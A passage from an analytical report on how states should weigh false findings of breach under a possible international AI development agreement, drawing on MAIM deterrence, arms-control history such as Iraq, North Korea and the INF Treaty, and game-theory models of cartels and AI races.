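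This is a good answer if the alternative is an unregulated race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such a race also raises the risk of escalation, but still counts escalation as a substantial drawback of deterrence. The answer is weaker if A and B already have an agreement with inspectors and hearings, because a private right to sabotage would let A bypass them. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably respond that an agreement needs a threat behind it, since wary rivals won't accept limits that nobody can enforce.

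They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But no country disables a foreign power grid in ordinary business, so a vague threat does almost no harm to innocent countries. Countries build data centers all the time, and a vague threat against some of them leaves B guessing which ones A will tolerate.

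Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague, and they want governments to keep talking about where it lies. If talks fail, they suggest, mild sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed the line. But only a guilty country would understand that signal. If B is simulating the weather when its machines start to fail, it won't know what A wants it to stop doing.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, objected that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections allow months or years. If they are right, A has time to intervene, but also time to inspect B's data center before attacking.

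### When attacking an innocent country looks rational

A government could wrongly attack another country without panicking or misreading anything. In the model that political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro present in *Known Unknowns* (2014), one state can secretly build weapons that would shift the balance of power, and its rival must decide on imperfect evidence whether to attack first. If the rival could see everything, there would be peace, because the first state would not start a program it expected to be attacked for before finishing. If a secret program might go unnoticed, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

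It will do so only if the shift in power would hurt it more than a preventive war. A simplified version shows why. Let *C* be the cost to country A of attacking B, let *E* be the harm to A if B completes a forbidden project, and let *q* be the probability that B has one. Assume that an attack always destroys the project. Attacking costs A *C* for certain, while waiting costs it *qE* on average, so A attacks when

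*q* > *C* / *E*.

This is the threshold formula applied to force, with *F* = *C* and *B* = *E* − *C*. If *C* is larger than *E*, A never attacks, however likely a forbidden project is. If *C* is 20 and *E* is 100, A attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a forbidden project is above 20%.

B can make the same calculation. Always cheating would be pointless because A would always attack, but if B never cheated, A would never attack and cheating would be safe. Suppose that A's evidence doesn't help it judge whether B is cheating, and that a finished project would be worth more to B than it cost. The only stable result is then for B to cheat just often enough to make A indifferent between attacking and not attacking, which is 20% of the time with these numbers. A attacks some of the time, and in 80% of those attacks B has not cheated.

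If a different method of attack reduces *C* to 5, B cheats only 5% of the time, but 95% of A's attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their fuller model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that isn't arming.

If data centers were built far from cities, as MAIM proposes, each strike would kill fewer people, but A would need less evidence to order one. *C* also leaves out the people who die in B, so a government that follows this rule will attack on weaker evidence than one that counts everyone's losses. In the model, the other half of MAIM's proposal, transparency, reduces both secret projects and mistaken attacks, because A no longer has to guess.

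### From sabotage to war

Suppose that A secretly damages the computers in B's undeclared data center, which B uses only to predict storms. B's engineers may take the failures for ordinary faults, in which case B loses some work and the episode ends there. But A may believe it has delayed a dangerous project and be more willing to do the same again.

If B discovers the sabotage and suspects A, it could ask for an explanation over a channel like the one Washington and Beijing agreed to open. A could then describe its suspicions, and B could let inspectors in. This is probably the best point to stop the escalation. But B would have to reward an attack by giving the attacker access, and A would have to admit to sabotaging a country it had never formally accused.

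Under MAIM, a guilty country can end the crisis by halting its project, but an innocent country has no such project to halt. It can shut down lawful work until A is satisfied, or refuse and protect its data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its AI development after repeated warnings and rejects calls for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent country might do both after an unexplained attack, out of the reciprocal fear that Schelling and Jervis described.

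A might then bomb the building. B could hardly hide the attack, and its government would face pressure at home to retaliate. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. Cyberattacks carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

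Officials would also have to interpret each move the same way. *Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence by sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". A commander who has never heard of MAIM might mistake a limited strike on a data center for the start of a general war.

Delaney expects an attacker to escalate gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate and chances to stop. He also estimates the odds in a case where the United States leads and China intervenes. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and then a 60% chance that the United States would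 back down. Together, these estimates give deterrence about a 25% chance of working as its supporters hope. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Both results concern a real American bid for superintelligence, and a country attacked by mistake might be even less willing to back down.

No one has a comparable estimate for false findings. Suppose, for illustration, that a false finding leads A to use force 20% of the time, that B answers with force in 40% of those cases, and that 10% of those exchanges become a major war. The chance of a major war is then 0.8%. Doubling each figure raises it to 6.4%. Analysts who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the risk of a major war.

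Some objections to MAIM are also reasons to think a mistaken war is less likely. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. A government that agreed with him might never attack. But a false alarm could concern a single building, and acting on it would not require hitting hundreds of sites.

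Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that each disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making AI infrastructure resilient. If B could absorb an attack, it could wait for an explanation before retaliating. But hidden and scattered data centers would be harder to inspect under an AI agreement, and A would have more reason to suspect them.

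### Iraq's real and imaginary breaches

The 2003 invasion of Iraq followed a formal finding that was mostly correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and to declare everything it had. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of those duties. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), the Council particularly cited Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors and to complete the required steps.

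The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to make a full declaration, and inspectors had to resume work within 45. If they reported interference or other failures to comply, the Council would meet at once to consider what to do.

Its members disagreed about what would happen then. France's representative said that the resolution had removed any automatic use of force. The American representative said that it did not stop any country from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing earlier UN resolutions. China and Russia stressed that only the inspectors could report violations. The United States could therefore reach its own conclusion and act on it, despite the agreed procedure.

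The returning inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons but did find missiles with a longer range than allowed. Iraq had begun destroying the missiles under supervision when the United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for the weapons. It reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). The group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and no credible sign that production had resumed. It also investigated 11 major depots with suspected links to chemical weapons and found plausible innocent explanations for the activity that analysts had noticed before the war. The Musayyib depot, which had seemed the strongest case, had no chemical weapons activity.

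| Charge against Iraq | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| It had obstructed inspectors | True |
| It had not declared everything it was required to | True; its intelligence service ran secret laboratories to test chemicals and poisons, sometimes on people |
| Its missiles exceeded the permitted range | True |
| It held large stocks of chemical weapons | False |
| It had biological weapons stocks and mobile factories for them | No evidence |
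| It was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program | No evidence |

By this report's definitions, the Council's finding about cooperation was correct, while the American and British charge that Iraq held banned weapons was a false finding. Both governments still used the material breach in their legal case for a war about weapons. Governments could misuse an AI agreement in the same way if it made obstruction a violation in itself.

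Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, puts the war's toll at about 300,000 violent deaths. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) compared the project's records with six surveys, rejected three of the surveys as seriously flawed, and found that the project's figures, with combatants included, lay near the middle of the reliable estimates. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) asked 2,000 randomly chosen households about deaths from every cause. It estimated that close to half a million more people had died than would have died without the war, as *The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll* (Rawaf, 2013) recounts.

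The false finding does not account for all of those deaths. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years for other reasons, and much of the killing came from an insurgency and a civil conflict that the invaders had not planned for. But Iraq's alleged weapons were the main public argument for the invasion, and without that argument President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair would have had much more trouble winning support. Debs and Monteiro think the war fits their model, because the Americans expected to win with little loss or expense and could not be sure that Iraq wasn't arming.

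### A medicine factory in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, three days after the New York Times revealed the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa on 7 August, killing more than 200 people. American officials said that the plant was helping to make the nerve agent VX and had links to Osama bin Laden. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the site, in which a laboratory had detected a chemical used to make VX.

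The plant made medicines for people and animals. The United States never produced convincing public evidence that the plant made anything else. In 1999 it released the owner's frozen assets instead of defending the freeze in court. Some officials continued to believe the charge, and nobody has conclusively ruled out that someone there handled the chemical. But the evidence was weak grounds for attacking another country, and the United States never asked to inspect the plant first.

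The same administration was trying to visit the North Korean tunnels that month. North Korea could have devastated Seoul, whereas Sudan had almost no means of retaliating. The American officials had also just seen their colleagues killed and feared another attack.

The missiles killed one person, and no wider war followed. But the plant had supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, later guessed that tens of thousands of people had died for lack of them, although no study has counted those deaths. So even a militarily limited strike can do most of its harm by interrupting services. If B's data center had been forecasting floods, a strike on it would also do damage well beyond the building.

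### Iran and the data centers in the Gulf

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran was not complying with its duty to account for nuclear material. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

The finding was correct, since Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. The finding probably did not cause the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and first planned to strike in April 2025, and Trump's 60-day deadline for nuclear talks had just passed. But the vote may have helped Israel defend its timing, because Israel could point to an official judgment that Iran was cheating.

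As in Iraq, the finding was narrower than the reason for the attack. The board had found failures in accounting for nuclear material, while Israel said it was stopping Iran from building a bomb. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

The fighting stopped after 12 days. Iran had responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, with advance warning, and a ceasefire followed within a day. This supports the view that governments can signal restraint even while exchanging strikes. But by the spring of 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, so Iran is a less reassuring example for MAIM than it may have seemed when Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply.

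In March 2026, during that second war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Nobody had accused Amazon or its hosts of breaching any limit on AI, so the attacks don't show how often a finding would lead to force. But they do weaken Wildeford and Delaney's argument that governments might hold back because launching missiles at data centers seemed unacceptable. Now that one government has attacked such sites in wartime, another would find it a little easier to imagine doing the same.

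### Suspects with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Sudan and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States treated the nuclear-armed Soviet Union very differently, even when it correctly suspected a violation. In 1983, American satellites spotted the huge Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in central Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along each country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a missile defense. The Soviets said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites.

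The Reagan administration called the radar a violation and kept demanding its removal. It raised the possibility of declaring a material breach, which could have justified leaving the treaty, but did not declare one. Soviet officials let American congressmen visit the site in 1987. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and then tore the radar down.

Diplomacy took six years, which someone with Iklé's concerns could call a poor response to open cheating. It worked partly because the Soviets had not finished the radar and could not hide it or copy it to another site, as a country could with an AI model. Still, this case and the mistaken charges against Moscow show that a breach finding against a nuclear power can lead to a long argument instead of an attack.

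The obvious explanation is fear of retaliation. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts with each other. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination through AI than nuclear war. In the simplified model, nuclear retaliation makes the cost of attacking (*C*) so high that almost no evidence would justify an attack.

The restraint has limits, even when the accusation is disputed. In May 2025 India fired missiles at Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, after accusing it of involvement in a massacre of tourists in Kashmir. Pakistan denied the charge and struck back, and the two countries fought for four days. Covert sabotage is easier to contemplate than a missile strike, because the attacker can hope the victim will blame a fault or someone else.

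A government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may also feel it must act on an alarm to keep its threat believable. Its fear of AI could matter even more. Leaders who think a rival's superintelligence would only put them at a serious disadvantage have good reason to avoid war with a nuclear power. If they think it would mean extinction, the harm from a completed project (*E*) is at least as great as the harm from a nuclear war, and the prospect of retaliation no longer rules out an attack. Mazarr expects leaders to stay calmer because he thinks advanced AI will arrive through many uneven steps, none of which will threaten a country with defeat.

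## Would a wrong finding end the agreement and restart the race?

A false finding could do great harm even if nobody fires a missile. Country A might accuse country B, B might walk out, and both might go back to building AI as fast as they can. The harm depends on how often a false finding would end an agreement and how dangerous the renewed race would be.

No court or police force would enforce an AI agreement between A and B. Each would comply mainly because it expects that if it cheats, the other will stop complying too. Economists have long studied this kind of cooperation among companies that fix prices, including what happens when the companies get unreliable information about each other.

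### Price wars without a cheat

In a cartel, rival firms agree to produce less to keep the price high, but each is tempted to sell a little more in secret. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when customers happen to buy less. So the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, earning less, and then cut production again.

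In the equilibrium of this model, where no firm can gain by changing its own plan, no firm cheats. Price wars still break out because weak demand sometimes pushes prices down. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, since each can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce. They fight the price war anyway because, if they didn't respond to low prices, a firm could overproduce without consequences and would do so.

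If A excuses every doubtful alarm, B has a reason to cheat. An agreement that relies on retaliation but has only poor evidence of breaches will therefore sometimes punish a party that kept its word.

But the punishment in the cartel is temporary. Green and Porter contrast their model with an earlier one by James Friedman, in which firms that suspect cheating never cooperate again. That threat does no harm if the evidence is perfect, because nobody has to carry it out. If prices are unreliable evidence of cheating, the first slump would end the cartel for good. Firms can also make price wars fewer and shorter by accepting a smaller profit in normal times. The equivalent for AI would be a looser limit, which a party would gain less by breaking.

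A and B would have one advantage over the cartel, because governments can impose sanctions on one country and keep the rest of an agreement going, while the cartel's members can punish only the whole industry at once. But the firms go back to cooperating knowing that nobody cheated. After a false finding, A would believe that B had cheated, and B would know that A had accused it wrongly.

### How long to hold a grudge

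Suppose B keeps its word but looks guilty in 5% of years. If A responds by ending cooperation forever, cooperation lasts 20 years on average and has only about an 8% chance of lasting 50. If A instead suspends cooperation for two years each time, the two countries cooperate for about 20 years between suspensions, or 91% of the time, for as long as the arrangement continues.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people behave when a partner's actions may be mistakes. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 volunteers played a game in pairs through computers. In each round, a player could pay 2 units to give the partner a benefit of 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. Thirty units were worth a dollar. Refusing to pay counted as a defection. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another, so games averaged about eight rounds.

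In most sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's. Other sessions, all with the 8-unit benefit, had an error rate of 1/16 or no errors at all. The results for that benefit, from the last four games of each session, were:

| Error rate | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating after punishing the partner |
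|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were more patient when a defection might be an accident, and many said afterward that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. A moderate error rate did not reduce cooperation, but a high one did. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

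Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies the players were using and simulated how well each would do against that mix. With the 8-unit benefit and the high error rate, a player who stopped cooperating forever after one defection could expect about 24 units a game. One who punished only after two defections in a row, and then forgave, could expect almost 30. One who waited for three bad rounds in a row but then never forgave could expect 29. Most of the gain therefore came from waiting before punishing rather than from forgiving afterward.

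A partner can exploit patience. Someone who punishes only after two defections in a row, for example, will never punish a partner who defects every other round. In the simulations with the 8-unit benefit, the best exploitative strategy beat the best cooperative strategy that people used by only 0.2%. With the 4-unit benefit, it won by about 5%. When the benefit was just 3 units, the most profitable strategy was never to cooperate. A's patience with B would make sense only if both gained a lot from the agreement.

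A defection was also less dangerous in the experiment than it could be under an AI agreement. A player who lost 8 units to a defection could recover in the next round, while a single secret training run might give B a lead that A could never reverse. And when the computer reversed a choice, the partner really did lose money, so the error was more like a company breaking the limit against its government's wishes than a false accusation of a breach.

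### Twenty years of possible mistakes

Even a small yearly chance of collapse adds up over time. Suppose a false finding ends the agreement 40% of the time. If the chance of a false finding is 5% a year, the agreement has a 2% chance of ending that way each year and about a 67% chance of surviving 20 years (0.98²⁰). If the chance is 50% a year, the agreement has about a 1% chance of surviving that long (0.8²⁰).

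| Yearly chance of a false finding | Chance of surviving 20 years if a false finding ends the agreement 10% of the time | Chance of surviving 20 years if it does so 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 67% |
| 20% | 67% | 19% |
| 50% | 36% | 1% |

The parties can therefore protect the agreement by making fewer mistakes or by making each mistake less destructive. In the earlier example of 200 data centers, monitoring produced about four false alarms a year. If A declared a breach on every alarm, and each false finding had a 40% chance of ending the agreement, the agreement would have about a 20% chance of lasting one year. If A waited for a fully independent second check, it would make a false finding only about once every 12 years, and the agreement would have about a 53% chance of lasting 20 years.

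These figures treat all false findings as equally dangerous, but the parties might get better at handling them, or each one might reduce the trust needed to survive the next. The 40% is also invented, and several real mistakes did less damage. Neither the disputed charges about 150-kiloton tests nor the false alarm in the Kara Sea ended a treaty.

### North Korea's stored plutonium

The 1994 agreement with North Korea survived the suspicions about Kumchang-ri, but not the next accusation. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret program to enrich uranium. Enrichment would give North Korea a second route to a bomb, besides the plutonium plants it had frozen. North Korea later denied that its officials had admitted to the program.

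In November the American-led consortium suspended its fuel oil shipments. North Korea then removed the seals and cameras from its plutonium plants, expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It extracted enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs from about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been in storage since 1994. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

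The charge was partly right. North Korea had obtained centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. But American intelligence agencies became less certain of the program's scale. In November 2002, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007, the agencies had only moderate confidence that the enrichment effort was continuing.

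The United States had good reason to object to the program, and it could argue that supplying oil to a cheat would invite more cheating. But the uranium plant was at best years from completion, while the plutonium already existed. The American response to an uncertain future danger ended the whole agreement and created an immediate one.

The collapse had other causes too. The two promised reactors were years behind schedule, and some members of the Bush administration had disliked the agreement from the start. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later wrote that the uranium intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. A finding may do the most damage when somebody in the accusing government already wants to leave. But such a government can also leave without a finding. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were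 reporting that Iran was complying.

### What Moscow believed about American germs

An agreement can also stay in force while a party secretly races. Some historians think that the Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 partly because it falsely believed that the United States was breaking the convention too. The United States had in fact renounced biological weapons in 1969, under President Richard Nixon, and shut down its offensive program.

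Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the American program had continued in secret. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no evidence of it. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying the program existed.

American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. In an article published in 2000, the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons program. If he is right, those reports helped persuade the Soviets to break the treaty.

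The belief's importance is disputed. The Soviet program began in the 1920s, without an American rival to prompt it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the program describes how ambitious biologists persuaded Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Military officers who wanted those weapons had a motive to believe, or claim to believe, that the Americans were building them too. The false belief may have caused the expansion, served as an excuse for it, or both.

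The Soviet government never made a formal breach finding, so a high threshold for findings would not have prevented this. The convention had no inspections, and Soviet leaders had no reliable way to learn that they were wrong. In an AI agreement, B might similarly conclude that A was cheating and start its own secret project without accusing A.

### Five years of argument over a missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended much more slowly. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the United States declared that Russia had broken the treaty by testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this and eventually said that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometers. It also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile-defense launchers in Romania that Russia said could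 fire cruise missiles.

The Americans spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance and persuading their allies of the evidence. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

Time helps a wrongly accused country only if it has some way to clear its name. If the American charge had been false, there were five years in which to discover the mistake, but the treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001. Russia put the missile on display in January 2019, but American officials stayed away because a static display could not establish the missile's range.

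Allied support probably made the finding more credible, but it did not save the treaty. The United States also had a motive to withdraw that was unrelated to Russian cheating, since China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

None of these agreements collapsed because of a wholly false finding. North Korea really was enriching uranium, the finding against Russia was probably correct, and the biological weapons convention is still in force. A 40% chance that a false finding ends an agreement therefore looks high for arms control in general, but it may be more reasonable for AI. The United States could argue about a Russian missile for five years because a few extra missiles did not threaten to leave it helpless. If A believed B was months from superintelligence, it might resume its training runs within days.

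### Racing against an enemy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled why a race makes developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much a team would hate to lose. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

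Suppose that there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing a safety level just under *s* − *d*. It prefers this to losing when

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d* / *e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only *d* / *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, that level is 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 1, the level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A false finding could greatly increase how much A and B fear each other's victory, even though it would not change what either could build. A race after a bitter accusation could then be more dangerous than one between the same countries had they never signed an agreement.

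Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger in their model rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is in a close race takes more risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions the same hazard. Taken alone, this suggests a race might be a little safer without inspectors. However, teams in the model choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot respond to a rival that slows down by slowing down too.

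*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses in a model of two competing firms. It assumes that development may cause a disaster that ends all profits, and that each firm can stop for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they stop before the risk grows too large. If the news travels slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time. If each also strongly suspects that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. A false finding could slow the news by leading B to expel A's inspectors, and it could make each government suspect more strongly that the other will never stop.

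Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives more reason for hope. It models firms that can slow down and speed up again. When the danger is low compared with the profits of getting ahead, the firms race. At intermediate levels, permanent racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When the danger is high enough, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The leader can then wait for its rival to catch up, after which both proceed at a safe speed. If governments behaved similarly, A and B could return to restraint after a false finding without negotiating a new treaty, provided both feared the technology enough.

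The same paper includes a less forgiving arrangement, in which both firms show restraint but race forever if either stops doing so. Fudenberg and Koh allow observations to arrive late, but never to be false. If observations could be false, one mistake would start a permanent race, as with the unforgiving strategy in the laboratory.

Economists disagree about whether fear of catastrophe would restrain countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race or pause, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. If so, the collapse of an agreement might be temporary. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect either side's choice between moving first and waiting. Under that model, even governments that expect disaster might race.

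*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, compares racing with restraint using illustrative numbers. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The fall depends heavily on another assumption, that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research is less productive than that, slowing down achieves less and losing an agreement does less harm.

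### How much a fragile agreement restrains

A skeptic might say that an agreement weak enough to collapse over one mistaken charge was not restraining anyone. The strategist Colin Gray similarly argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can reach serious arms control agreements only when they hardly need them. If A and B were already looking for a way out, a false finding would only let them leave sooner and with a better excuse.

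This is a good reason not to blame the finding for everything that follows. But a fragile agreement can still restrain its parties a great deal. Green and Porter's cartel keeps prices high until a chance fall in demand starts a price war. The agreement with North Korea kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years before it collapsed in about three months. Even after that, North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it had stopped building under the freeze.

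The harm also depends on how long the agreement would otherwise have lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause AI development while safety research continues. The number of chips they have keeps growing, so a cheat could catch up more and more quickly, and the partners have to pay for more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. A false finding that ended this agreement in month 18 would deprive the parties of only a few weeks of restraint, while one in month 2 would deprive them of well over a year. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and an early false finding would do correspondingly more harm.

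Gan assumes that every finding is true. In practice, more intensive monitoring would probably also produce more false alarms, and the parties would have less time to check them.

The benefit of the pause is uncertain. In the same paper, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they first pause for a year, and 7% if they pause for two. These figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's program, for example by using its own AI defensively. If the other program finishes anyway, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%. Someone who expects that outcome would have much less reason to worry about a false finding that cut the pause short.

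### Chips that pile up during a pause

An agreement that stops large training runs may not stop countries from buying chips, since they also need chips to run finished models for customers. When the agreement ends, they can use those chips in the race. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. On these assumptions, after a two-year pause each country would have 16 times as much computing power as at the start and could do research four times as fast.

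By Gan's equations, development that would have taken the leader 18 months without a pause would take about 11 months after a one-year pause and about six and a half after a two-year one. The leader would also have less time to stop and fix a safety problem before the follower caught up. It would have 12 months at the start, but less than six after a two-year pause.

A faster race is not necessarily more dangerous. Counting the two-year pause, the leader would finish after about 30 months instead of 18, and safety researchers would have all that time to work. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls in Gan's main calculation, even though chips accumulate. But if the researchers learned little during the pause, the main effect of the chip buildup would be to leave governments six months to react to dangerous progress instead of 18.

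The parties could prevent the buildup by capping the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. That would slow the race after a false finding and give A and B more time to discover the mistake before either had gained much from leaving. But it would also leave businesses with fewer chips for ordinary uses of AI while the agreement lasted.

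## What the two costs imply for the threshold

Country A's threshold is *F* / (*F* + *B*), where *F* is the harm done by a false finding and *B* is the net harm averted by acting on a real breach. Nobody has measured *F* or *B*, but a rough calculation with invented inputs can still show whether the threshold is nearer to 1% or 50%, and which inputs are most worth debating. The calculation counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, so each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of one unit.

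Suppose that a false finding against country B has a 10% chance of leading to a strike on its data centers, that one such strike in five grows into a major war, and that the war is half as bad as an AI catastrophe. The expected loss from war is 0.10 × 0.20 × 50 = 1 unit. Suppose also that the finding has a 40% chance of ending the agreement, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percentage points higher without it. That adds 0.40 × 10 = 4 units, so *F* is 5.

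Suppose that if B really is cheating, ignoring the breach carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and acting on it works half the time. Declaring the breach then averts 10 units. But a correct finding can start a war as easily as a false one, so we subtract the same 1 unit, leaving *B* at 9. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 9), or about 36%.

Someone who favored one-sided precaution might put *F* at 0.1, to cover an apology and some compensation, and *B* at 20, assuming that acting always works and never starts a war. The threshold would then be about 0.5%. Inspections have a separate threshold. If an inspection does 0.2 units of harm to an innocent country and averts the same 9 units when the country is guilty, A should ask for one whenever the chance of a breach is above about 2%.

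In the invented monitoring example, an alarm about a site like B's data center had about an 8% chance of being right.

| Response | Harm if B is innocent | Net harm averted if B is guilty | Threshold | What A does at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a breach, by one-sided precaution | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% | Declares |
| Declare a breach, counting war and collapse | 5 | 9 | 36% | Does not declare |
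| Inspect | 0.2 | 9 | 2% | Inspects |

If the probability of a breach is 8%, declaring one would lead to an expected loss, including war and collapse, 3.9 units higher than doing nothing. That is as bad as raising the chance of an AI catastrophe by almost four percentage points. Inspecting would lead to an expected loss about half a unit lower than doing nothing.

The inspection might settle whether A should declare a breach if it worked like the fully independent second check in the monitoring example. If it confirmed the alarm, the chance of a breach would rise to about 80%, and A could declare one. If it found nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%.

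The assumption that an inspection averts as much harm as a breach finding is generous, because inspections take time and can miss things. But at 8%, an inspection is worthwhile even if it averts only about a quarter as much harm.

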